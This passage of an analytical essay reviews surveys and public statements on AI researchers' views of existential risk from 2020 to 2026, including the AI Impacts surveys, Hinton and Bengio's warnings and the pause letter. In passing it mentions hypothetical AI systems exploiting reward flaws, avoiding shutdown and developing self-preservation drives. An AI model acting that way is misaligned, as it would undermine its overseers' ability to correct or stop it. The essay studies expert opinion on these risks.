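In 2020, NeurIPS tried to address the second obstacle by requiring authors, for the first time, to include a statement on the broader impact of their work, including possible harms. Researchers had seemed ready for something like this. In the 2019 survey, 59% agreed that institutions should review research before publication if it had some chance of causing harm, even though the question described the review as a discussion of at least an hour, involving the lead and senior authors, that could lead them to withhold part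 of the work.

NeurIPS required much less, and authors who foresaw no consequences for society could say so in their compulsory statement. Ethics advisers reviewed some of the papers, and the conference rejected four of more than 9,000 submissions on ethical grounds. The following year, it replaced the statement with a checklist that included a question about negative impacts.

The requirement shows that a conference can change what thousands of researchers write within a year, much faster than anyone could persuade them one at a time. It is much weaker evidence of what they valued, because an author with a deadline could write a paragraph about harm without believing it or changing the research. The organisers also did not ask anyone to consider systems more capable than people, so an author could meet the requirement in full by discussing only biased data or the electricity used in training.

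## 2022 to 2024: language models, public warnings and the large surveys

Language models are programs that learn to predict text. By 2022 the largest could answer questions and write computer code, but few people outside the field had used one until OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Between February and August 2022, three teams asked researchers about advanced AI. Their results show what researchers thought just before the public and the press began to take notice.

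### The Gates interviews

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of AI, focusing on its risks. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, Gates selected 92 of them at random from submissions to the 2021 NeurIPS and ICML conferences and found the other five through recommendations.

*Interviews with 97 AI Researchers* reports that the topics discussed included two arguments much like Russell's. The first, the alignment problem, is that a powerful system may pursue a badly specified goal. The second concerns instrumental incentives, such as the incentive to avoid being switched off. The researchers were fairly evenly split on whether each argument was valid.

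About three quarters expected AI to match people eventually, though many thought this would take more than 50 years. Most of those who thought it would never happen said they couldn't see current methods leading to it. Some who rejected the alignment argument thought researchers would solve the problem in the normal course of development, or that companies would test systems and catch faults before release. This is close to Shah's 2019 case for optimism, but without his assumption of gradual progress. Others thought nobody would give a system such a badly designed goal. That reply seems weak, because when a system exploits a flaw in its reward, its designers had usually thought the reward was fine.

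Gates also asked 55 of the researchers whether they might work on alignment, and 13 showed some interest. That share is probably too high, because Gates was less likely to ask people who had rejected the arguments. Almost all of the 13 said they would need to learn more, or would need a specific research question or some incentive. Some of those who declined wanted to see the problem in existing systems first. These answers support what Russell and Steinhardt had said in 2014, that researchers lacked well-defined problems as much as they lacked conviction.

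Five or six months later, Gates contacted the researchers again. Of the 82 who replied, 42 said that the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 said it had led them to do something new at work. This is a much larger effect than Field found with short written texts. A conversation can address a listener's own objections, which may explain the larger effect, but it is also harder to tell an interviewer that the conversation made no difference. In *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, Gates (2022) looked for traits that would predict whose beliefs would change, but called the process messy and gave up on releasing a version that showed the work. The interviews are some evidence that individual conversations can persuade researchers, but they provide hardly any evidence about which researchers will be persuaded.

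### What language researchers thought of one another

Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP) in May and June 2022 for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). They counted 6,323 people who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. Of these, 327 (about 5%) took part. Respondents agreed or disagreed with statements, with no neutral option, and then guessed what share of their colleagues would agree.

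Of those who took a side, 58% agreed that understanding the development of AGI, and its benefits and risks, should be a significant priority for NLP researchers. People could agree with this whether they were enthusiastic or worried about AGI. A better measure of worry is the 36% who thought it plausible that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Some respondents commented that they would have agreed with a milder comparison. On the other hand, someone who put the chance at only 2% could reasonably call it plausible.

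Of the respondents, 87% expected future NLP research to be good for the world on balance, and 23% both expected this and thought a catastrophe was plausible.

Respondents often misjudged one another's views. The largest error concerned scaling, the practice of making models more capable mainly by using more data and computing power. Respondents guessed that 47% of their colleagues thought scaling up existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17% did. They also underestimated the share of colleagues who wanted to draw more on neighbouring sciences, such as linguistics, by 29 percentage points. Respondents who were completely confident in their guesses had the largest average error.

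However, respondents predicted their colleagues' views on AGI fairly accurately, expecting the field to be divided over whether it deserved priority, as it was. This counts against Yudkowsky's claim, part of his fire alarm argument, that researchers take their colleagues' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. Respondents also underestimated, by more than 15 points, how many colleagues thought NLP was good for the world, so pessimists may have been heard out of proportion to their numbers. The sample probably exaggerates how well researchers knew each other's views on AGI, because 37% of respondents had heard about the survey on Twitter, where people argued about AGI constantly. Even so, there was little sign that most researchers were privately worried and waiting for someone else to speak first.

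### Hinton and Bengio change their minds

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. All three had signed the 2015 letter on robust and beneficial AI, but none was known for worrying about extinction. In 2023 Hinton and Bengio began warning of it publicly.

Hinton left Google in May 2023 so he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how that would affect the company. He told the *New York Times* that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or further, but no longer did. He now estimated 5 to 20 years, without much confidence.

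Hinton explained his reasons to *MIT Technology Review*. The largest language models had at most about a trillion connections, compared with about 100 trillion in a human brain, yet GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March, contained far more knowledge than any one person. He concluded that such models might have a better way of learning than the brain does. The comparison is loose, because a language model is also trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and that alone may explain the difference in knowledge. His other reason seems stronger. Identical copies of a digital model can learn different things and share them immediately, which people cannot do.

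Bengio's expectations changed similarly. He had thought human-level AI was at least decades away, but in 2023 he gave a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 20 years for superhuman AI. In an essay that August, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he tried to explain why he had not worried sooner. He had known the arguments for years, partly from a book by Stuart Russell. But he wrote that researchers want to feel good about their work and believe it benefits society, which makes it easy to look away from evidence that it might do great harm. Thinking about the future of his children and grandchild made the danger harder to ignore. He told the BBC that he felt "lost" over his life's work.

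Bengio's explanation cannot show that he was right to change his mind, because a belief held for bad motives can still be true. Critics also applied this kind of reasoning to the people giving the warnings, saying that scientists may enjoy thinking they have built something powerful enough to end the world.

If attachment to their own work makes researchers less worried about AI, those who have spent longest in the field should be the least worried. Grace and colleagues found a modest pattern of this kind in their 2023 survey. Of all respondents, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 51% of those with ten or more years in their current area and 48% of those with twenty or more. But people with twenty years in the field have also seen more failed predictions about AI, which could explain the difference just as well. And the most heavily cited researchers, who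 have the most to lose, were nearly as worried as everyone else.

Both men revised their expected date first and became alarmed afterwards. The watershed theory of 2013 predicted this sequence for the whole field. But they are only two people, and their colleague LeCun saw the same systems and was not alarmed.

### The pause letter and the extinction statement

On 22 March 2023, about a week after the release of GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. The letter listed several dangers, from propaganda and lost jobs to "loss of control of our civilization". More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Bengio, Russell, Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder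 Steve Wozniak.

No leading laboratory announced a pause in response. Hinton, who was still at Google when the letter appeared, did not sign it, and later said that if people in America stopped, people in China would not. Yudkowsky did not sign because he thought it asked for too little. He called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs in *Time*. The list of signatories is therefore a poor guide to who was worried, since it leaves out some of the most worried people.

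The surveys better show what researchers thought of a slowdown. In October 2023 Grace and colleagues asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. 5% chose "much slower" and 30% "somewhat slower", while 38% chose faster progress and 27% the current speed. Respondents were told to assume that any change would affect all projects equally, so fear of falling behind China or a rival company should not explain the result.

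The Center for AI Safety took a different approach in its one-sentence statement of 30 May, which placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories did not have to agree on how or when extinction might happen, or on how to prevent it. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

The 2015 open letter gained wide support by leaving out extinction. In 2023, many of the field's leading figures signed a one-sentence statement that mentioned it, and a junior researcher who raised the subject could no longer be dismissed as lacking technical credentials. This was probably the clearest change in the field that year. But the statement did not commit its signatories to anything, and three of them went on running companies that were racing to build more capable systems.

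### Why others refused

After someone added his name to the pause letter, LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, wrote that he had not signed it and disagreed with its premise. He called the idea that AI threatened humanity "preposterously ridiculous". His main argument was that nobody yet knew how to build a machine as intelligent as a dog, let alone a person, so it was too early to discuss how to make one safe. He told the BBC that nobody in 1930 could have explained how to make a turbojet safe, because nobody had invented it yet. He also thought people were projecting a human desire for dominance onto machines.

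The turbojet argument is similar to Karnofsky's point in 2013 that safety work might go better once researchers had real systems to study. The strength of LeCun's argument depends on his technical view that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence. If they would, the basic design already existed in 2023. His point about dominance does not apply to Russell's version of the worry, which does not depend on AI having a desire to dominate.

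Andrew Ng, who had co-founded Google Brain and by then ran an AI education company, called the six-month pause "a terrible idea". He thought it would delay useful applications in fields such as education and health care. He also thought that only governments could enforce it, and that their doing so would set a bad precedent. When the extinction statement appeared, he replied that AI would help people deal with pandemics, climate change and asteroids, so anyone who wanted humanity to survive should want AI to develop faster.

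That October Ng went further and said that some large companies were encouraging fear of extinction because they wanted rules that would burden competitors who released their models freely. This is a reasonable suspicion about the companies that signed, but it doesn't explain Hinton, who gave up his job before speaking out, or the many academics with no product to protect. Ng was open to discussing the risks. After talking with Hinton in June 2023, he reported that they agreed AI scientists needed to reach some consensus about them, as climate scientists had about climate change.

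Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, doubted the idea of superintelligence behind the warnings. She argued that intelligence can't grow without limit while common sense and an understanding of people lag behind, as they do in the familiar stories of a machine that can outwit all of humanity but destroys the world by taking an instruction too literally. This is a good argument against the cruder stories. The usual reply is that a system may understand what people want and still not pursue it, which is close to what Steinhardt argued in 2015.

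In June 2023 Mitchell and LeCun debated Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark in Toronto on whether AI research posed an existential threat. About two thirds of the audience thought so beforehand, and slightly fewer did afterwards.

Another group of critics objected that talk of extinction drew attention away from harm that AI was already doing. The pause letter had cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a well-known paper about large language models. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, publicly rejected the letter. They wanted regulators to deal with the exploitation of workers, the use of other people's data, and the concentration of power in a few companies. In their view, harm comes from the decisions of people and companies, and warnings about powerful future machines make it harder to see who is responsible.

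Two studies suggest that worry about catastrophe need not displace worry about AI's present harms. In a study published in 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed news headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias or misinformation. Researchers also seem able to hold both worries. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 86% of the researchers who rated a list of scenarios said that false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. For each of the other scenarios, including a powerful system with badly set goals, more than 30% said the same. But the critics were mainly complaining about money, legislation and politicians' time, which are more limited than worry, and neither result shows that these were unaffected.

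### The surveys of 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts surveyed the field in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT and the public warnings, and again in October 2023, after them. The first survey went to a random half of the people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and 738 (17%) responded. The second also covered three more conferences and a journal. It went to 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 responses (15%).

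All respondents had to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and divide 100% among five possible long-run effects, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each also answered one of the direct questions about extinction below, which AI Impacts assigned at random.

| Question | Median (mean), 2022 | Median (mean), 2023 | Gave at least 10%, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the 100% given to "extremely bad" | 5% (14%) | 5% (9%) | 38% |
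| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% (15.7%) | 5% (16.2%) | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems causes the same | 10% (20.5%) | 10% (19.4%) | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | not asked | 5% (14.4%) | 41% |

The means are well above the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high answers. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) includes every answer from the 2022 survey to the question with five outcomes. The share of researchers who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 50% chance rose from 3% in the 2016 survey to 9% in 2022. The median was 5% in both surveys, so it did not reflect the growth of this small, very worried group.

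Most respondents were nevertheless optimistic. In 2023, 68% thought that good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among all respondents, 58% gave it at least that chance, so more than half of the people who saw this much risk were optimists. In a survey of 216 computer science professors that year by the Generation Lab, a polling company, a similar share, 72%, were optimistic about where AI would end up.

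Wording had a large effect on the answers. The direct question about extinction or disempowerment produced a mean of 16%, but the same group gave only 9% to "extremely bad" outcomes when they had to divide 100% among all the outcomes. The second figure should have been at least as high, because "extremely bad" should cover extinction as well as other disasters. Perhaps people give disaster a smaller number when they have to take each point from another outcome. Asking about extinction alone may also make it easier to imagine.

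Respondents also accepted some parts of the case for worry more readily than others. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, 82% thought it likely that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals. Only 20% thought it more likely than not that users in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. But of the eleven traits the survey listed for AI systems in 2043, respondents considered "take actions to attain power" the least likely. Many researchers seem to have expected AI systems to be surprising and hard to understand without expecting them to seek power. 55% attributed people's concerns about future risks from AI largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

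### The dispute over the method

In January 2024 newspapers reported that researchers in a survey saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Some researchers complained that the survey was biased, and Scientific American published several of their complaints, along with replies from Katja Grace, who led the survey.

One criticism concerned funding. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support efforts to reduce existential risk, paid for much of the work. Grace answered that she had written one of the best pieces arguing against the idea that AI will drive humanity extinct, and that her colleagues held a wide range of views. Funders can influence which questions a survey includes, but it is harder to see how they could influence thousands of anonymous answers. AI Impacts also published its questions and analysis plan in advance.

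The complaint about framing was more serious. Thomas Dietterich pointed out that some questions told respondents to assume that HLMI would be built, which not every researcher accepts. The question with five outcomes did require that assumption, but the three direct questions did not, and people's answers to them were as high or higher, so the assumption can't explain the alarming numbers. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. He objected that it asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. The objection is fair, because the answers combine many different scenarios, some of which the respondents may have barely thought about.

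Margaret Mitchell noted that the survey left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the venues they added in 2023 had opinions very similar to those from the original two. But the added venues were also technical, so the comparison doesn't show whether including ethics conferences would have changed the results. The choice of venues was still reasonable for a survey of the people who build machine learning methods.

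The low response rate could matter more. The organisers replied that 15% is normal, since surveys sent to more than 20,000 people usually get about 10%. A normal response rate can still produce a biased sample, so their direct tests for bias are more useful. They compared 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents and found that, besides the shortage of people from industry, women were only 66% as common among those who responded. People in Asia responded at 84% of the average rate. Most of the characteristics they compared were not significantly related to what people expected from HLMI, though women expected extreme outcomes less often. The organisers also checked whether people left once they saw what the survey was about. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% finished, and nobody could skip the question with five outcomes.

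The invitations were vaguely worded, but they linked to earlier surveys and named some of the organisers, so a curious recipient could have found out more. Some prominent researchers worried about AI safety responded. The list of participants who agreed to be named includes Bengio and Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety.

The tests also give some idea of how large the bias might be. The organisers found the biggest difference in response rates between academia and industry, a factor of about 1.6. If opinion mattered as much, and worried people were 1.6 times as likely to respond, the true share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance would be 28% instead of 38%. If they were less likely to respond by the same factor, it would be 50%. It would be surprising if opinion mattered more than this, given how little the invitation revealed.

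Dietterich also doubted that most respondents had analyzed the risk carefully. Grace and colleagues reply that researchers' knowledge of the technology makes their guesses useful even if they aren't expert forecasters. They cite a study showing how much the answer can depend on which experts are asked. Karger and colleagues (2023) asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events, for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. Nobody knows which group is closer to the truth, because superforecasters earned their records on questions that resolve within a few years, and AI experts may have no forecasting record at all.

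### Dates moved, but probabilities hardly did

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers' forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years closer, and their forecast for the automation of all occupations moved 48 years closer, from 2164 to 2116. Their forecasts for individual tasks moved by an average of only one year. ChatGPT seems to have changed researchers' general sense of where the field was heading more than their view of any particular task.

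Researchers' estimates of the probability of disaster changed little overall. The means for the two repeated questions about extinction were nearly the same, while the mean for extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, which could suggest some reassurance. Only about 150 people had answered each extinction question in 2022, so the surveys could have missed a real change of three or four points.

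These results are compatible because the repeated questions had no deadline. A researcher who thinks that advanced AI has a 5% chance of ending in disaster whenever it arrives has no reason to change that number just because she expects it sooner. But her estimate of the chance of disaster within a given period should rise. Suppose she raises her estimate of the chance that HLMI will arrive within 30 years from 40% to 60%. The chance that it arrives by then and ends in disaster rises from 2% to 3%, even though her 5% estimate is unchanged. Only the question about the next 100 years could have detected such a change, and AI Impacts had not asked it before 2023.

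Still, if safety research takes a long time, an earlier date should make disaster somewhat more likely, because it leaves less time for that research. Perhaps few respondents made this connection. ChatGPT may have reassured others, since it mostly did what people asked. Respondents' views on how suddenly AI would improve hardly changed either. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at everything within two years of HLMI. Shah's estimate of the risk had depended heavily on how sudden this improvement would be.

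Support for safety research also rose mostly before the forecasts changed much. The share of respondents who wanted society to give it more priority rose from about half in 2016 to 68% in 2022, while the expected date of HLMI moved by only one year. In 2023 the expected date moved 13 years earlier, but the share rose only to 70%. Most of the increase therefore came before ChatGPT, the pause letter and the extinction statement.

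## 2025 to early 2026: what researchers worry about and what they work on

Two surveys published in 2025 and 2026 got very different results, mostly because they asked different questions. Field found that 78% of 111 AI experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. O'Donovan and colleagues asked thousands of AI researchers to name the one thing that most worried them about AI, and only about 3% named existential risk. Both results are probably about right for those who answered.

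### Agreeing that researchers should be concerned

Field emailed the survey to 1,090 people, and about 10% responded. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS, but Field also wrote to about 100 PhD students, roughly 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from ERA, the Cambridge fellowship programme that supported the survey. Two thirds of the respondents were academic researchers, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers.

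Including safety researchers raised the result only slightly. Even if all of the roughly ten safety researchers agreed with the statement, about 75% of the other respondents must have agreed. Self-selection could matter more, since Field acknowledges that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond.

Respondents could also agree with the statement without saying how likely a catastrophe was, what would count as one, or whether they would change their own work because of it. In the same survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. Field's detailed results put agreement with the first statement at 77%. The two shares add up to 120%, so at least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both. They may think that their profession should watch for catastrophes and that public debate exaggerates the risk, but it would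 be misleading to count them as people who have become worried about it.

Field also looked at which beliefs tended to go together, and found two clusters:

- AI as a controllable tool. People with this view tended to agree that future AI systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off a system that behaves badly, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. They also wanted AGI sooner.
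- AI as an uncontrollable agent. People with this view tended to expect drives for self-preservation and control to emerge in advanced systems, and wanted researchers to be concerned about catastrophe.

The two clusters are tendencies, and many respondents probably belonged to neither. Field linked two beliefs wherever their correlation was at least 0.25, which is fairly weak. On the statement that future AI systems will be tools without their own goals, academics averaged 3.09 on a scale from 1 to 5, and respondents overall were not strongly split between the extremes.

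Most respondents knew little AI safety vocabulary. A third had at most heard of the alignment problem, and 58% had at most heard of scalable oversight. The share was 63% for instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals will pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of this idea, but in the full results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

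People can have met an idea without knowing its name. Most respondents didn't know the term instrumental convergence, but 51% agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced systems, which is close to what that idea predicts. Unfamiliarity also extended beyond safety terms, as 43% of all respondents were unfamiliar with empirical risk minimization, the standard term in machine learning theory for choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training data.

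### Naming one greatest worry

O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed researchers who had written papers posted to an online research archive between January 2020 and February 2024, in the categories for AI, machine learning, computer vision and language. This sample included people whom conference-based surveys miss, such as scientists who use AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. The team sent invitations in June 2024, offered no payment, and analysed 4,260 responses, more than three quarters of them from people at universities or research organisations. They released the full set of questions with commentary on the responses in 2025, and published the paper in March 2026, nearly two years after the survey.

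The open question about respondents' greatest worry received 3,718 answers. The team sorted them by hand into 51 categories, assigning each answer to up to three. The largest categories were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the loss of jobs (7.1%). Existential risk accounted for 3.4%.

Every percentage was bound to be small with so many categories. Worries about advanced AI also appeared under alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI itself (2.0%), unspecified worries about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Together with existential risk, these categories add up to 12%, but the same answer may appear in more than one of them, so the true combined share is between 4% and 12%. The 12% also includes some people who were not worried about losing control. For example, one person whose answer was counted under "advanced AI" only said that AGI was the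 most interesting issue.

The same adjustment also raises the figures for competing worries. Nearly a quarter of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. So existential risk and closely related risks were a minority concern by any reasonable count, but not as rare as one would think from the 3% figure.

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than potential superintelligence. Answers to the open question don't establish this, because a person who names unemployment may also expect superintelligence. In the same survey, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed, although each respondent had to decide what AGI meant. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5%, compared with 1% of those who did not). They were also much more likely to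 want AI developed as quickly as possible.

### How both results can be true

O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers to name their greatest worry, so the result doesn't show how many would have put existential risk second or tenth. Field measured agreement with statements, which doesn't show how many researchers would have put existential risk first. Both results are possible if most researchers accept that catastrophe is a proper subject for them to think about, but very few think about it more than anything else.

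Researchers also tend to see both large risks and large benefits in AI. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey of 2,352 AI scientists in which Bao and colleagues classed 41% as ambivalent, meaning that they saw both as high, and only 21% as simply positive. In O'Donovan and colleagues' own survey, 87% said that the benefits outweighed the risks or balanced them, and 9% said that the risks were greater. A respondent who chose "balanced" could still have been very worried about the risks.

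The word "catastrophic" also causes confusion. Field used it without a threshold, while *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses as examples. For that study, 272 AI experts rated 24 kinds of risk in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after learning what the others thought. They gave 18 of these risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic results by 2030 if the world carried on as usual. They still put five above 10% if practical countermeasures were taken: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power.

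These numbers are less alarming than they look beside a 5% chance of extinction, because a bad hurricane can also cause a financial loss of $100 billion. Someone could accept all of the Delphi panel's estimates and still think the chance of extinction is negligible. The panel's results do suggest that by late 2025 many experts expected serious harm within five years, a worry that does not depend on HLMI.

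The two samples also have different weaknesses. Chance alone could have moved Field's 78% by about eight points in either direction, and the industry results come from only about 18 people, so they show little about companies. O'Donovan and colleagues had enough responses to keep the chance error on their 3.4% below one point, but about 95% of the people they invited did not finish the survey. Still, for the true share to be as high as 10%, people whose main worry was existential risk would have had to be only about a third as likely to respond as everyone else, and it is hard to see why they would have been.

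### The fourth AI Impacts survey

The best evidence that the same researchers can give both kinds of answer is AI Impacts' fourth survey, which ran in December 2024 but was not public until September 2026. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls it the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although AI Impacts' 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the organisers sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. They received 2,052 responses, or about 10%, and analysed 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake.

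The table shows the results for the main repeated questions. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* gives the exact wording of the two questions about extinction or disempowerment. A dash means the organisers did not ask the question that year or press coverage gave no figure for it.

| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents (response rate) | 352 (21%) | 738 (17%) | 2,778 (15%) | 1,580 (10%) |
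| Year by which HLMI has an even chance of existing | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 | 2042 |
| Chance that the long-run effect of HLMI is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", median | 5% | 5% | 5% | – |
| Chance of "future AI advances" causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, median (mean) | – | 5% (15.7%) | 5% (16.2%) | 10% (18.3%) |
| Chance of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing the same, median (mean) | – | 10% (20.5%) | 10% (19.4%) | – |
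| Society should prioritise AI safety research more or much more | 47% | 68% | 70% | 72% |
| Slower global AI progress over the next five years would make the respondent most optimistic | – | – | 35% | 34% |

The first report on the 2022 survey (Grace, 2022) gave 2059 as the date for HLMI, and Portfolio uses that figure too. The later analysis moved it to 2060, a trivial difference. Respondents in 2024 gave an even chance of automating every occupation by 2098, 56 years after their date for HLMI. That difference was 69 years in 2023, and the organisers still cannot fully explain the gap.

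The median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but few people need to have changed their minds. In 2023, 47% of those who answered the general question gave at least 10%, just short of the half needed to make 10% the median. In 2024, 51% of those who answered any of three versions of the question did. Because respondents prefer round numbers, few answers fall between 5% and 10%, so a shift of four people in every hundred can be enough to move the median from one to the other. Researchers had become somewhat more worried, but not twice as worried, and the mean estimate rose by only two percentage points.

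In this round, the forecast date for HLMI moved five years earlier. Portfolio notes that respondents put it 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away in 2024. Eight years of that 27-year drop were elapsed time, and the other 19 were a change in the forecast. This is the first round in which the date moved earlier and the median risk rose, as the watershed theory would predict. But respondents still expected to wait nearly two decades, longer than the ten years that Steinhardt had said might change his choice of work.

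The share of researchers who wanted slower progress did not grow either. In 2024, 34% preferred faster progress, 29% the current speed and 34% slower progress. Support for "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%, so support for "somewhat slower" must have fallen from 30% to about 25%. The rise in support for "much slower" seems to have come mostly from people who already wanted a slowdown.

Respondents were also asked about various scenarios for the next 30 years, and 83% said that false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 77% said so about large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Between 69% and 72% said the same about authoritarian control, inequality, and dangerous groups gaining powerful tools such as engineered viruses. Only 46% said it about a powerful AI system with badly set goals, yet half of respondents gave extinction or disempowerment at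 least a 10% chance. O’Donovan and colleagues found roughly the same order of concerns.

AI Impacts argues in its methods *FAQ* that the finding is robust because respondents in 2023 gave similar answers to four versions of the extinction question. This agreement helps rule out a problem with one particular phrase. But every version mentioned extinction, so comparing them cannot show how often researchers think about it unprompted, for which the open question is better.

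Opinions also varied widely. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania reports that a quarter of researchers put the risk at 1% or less and a quarter put it at 25% or more, in a December 2024 survey that appears to be this one. Hanania concludes that the field cannot agree on anything. One reader replied that policy should be very similar whether the chance of extinction is 2% or 17%, because both are far too high. This seems right about funding safety research, which is worth doing at either number, but is less convincing about halting AI development, where the lost benefits also matter.

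The fall in the response rate to 10% makes this survey somewhat less reliable than the last. If researchers who gave an answer of at least 10% were 1.6 times as likely to respond as others, the true share would be 39% instead of 51%. If they were less likely to respond by the same factor, it would be 62%. The organisers also think the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading companies, because those companies publish less and less at the venues used for the sample. These researchers have the most access to the newest systems. The answers were also 21 months old when the survey was published.

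### An audience that was already worried

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a small test of whether arguments can change people's minds. At a Harvard event on 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin of the Harvard physics department then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected beforehand. One was that language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions at the end.

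About 180 people attended, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after. The main question was nearly the same as AI Impacts' question about extinction or disempowerment, but respondents had to assume that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded, and they chose from seven ranges. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean, calculated from the middle of each range, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people chose a higher range the second time, six chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one.

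The effect depended heavily on how much people already knew:

| Heard or read about the arguments before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Only two of the ten self-described experts moved down, so their result could easily be due to chance. The pattern among the others is more convincing, and is what we would expect if people are easiest to persuade when they first hear an argument. Newcomers also became more confident in their answers after about an hour.

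The event provides little evidence about machine learning researchers. Only eight of the 89 were faculty members or academic researchers in any subject, and people who choose to spend an evening on a book with that title are unusual. The attendees' median answer started around 50%, ten times that of AI Impacts' respondents in 2023. Soares, who gave the talk, also co-wrote the paper. The second survey came straight after his talk, and nobody checked whether the changes lasted. Some people may have raised their answers because the event was plainly meant to get them to do so.

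Interviews with people in AI safety have a similar selection problem. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, recorded interviews with 22 current and former employees of leading AI companies. It had released 12 of them when the Czech news article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* (SMARTmania) described them. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about one half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, which he considered absurdly high. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and says that they are not representative and that members of safety teams are heavily over-represented.

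Irving's estimate is far above what most researchers would give, but Nanda's minimum matches the median answer from ordinary conference authors in AI Impacts' fourth survey, although the survey question also covered severe disempowerment. Nanda works on reducing the risk and told Palisade that he would leave if he didn't believe his work did so. Most of the authors who gave similar numbers work on something else. At least some of the difference between safety specialists and their colleagues is therefore in what they think they should do about a 10% chance of disaster.

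### Whether reading leads to worry

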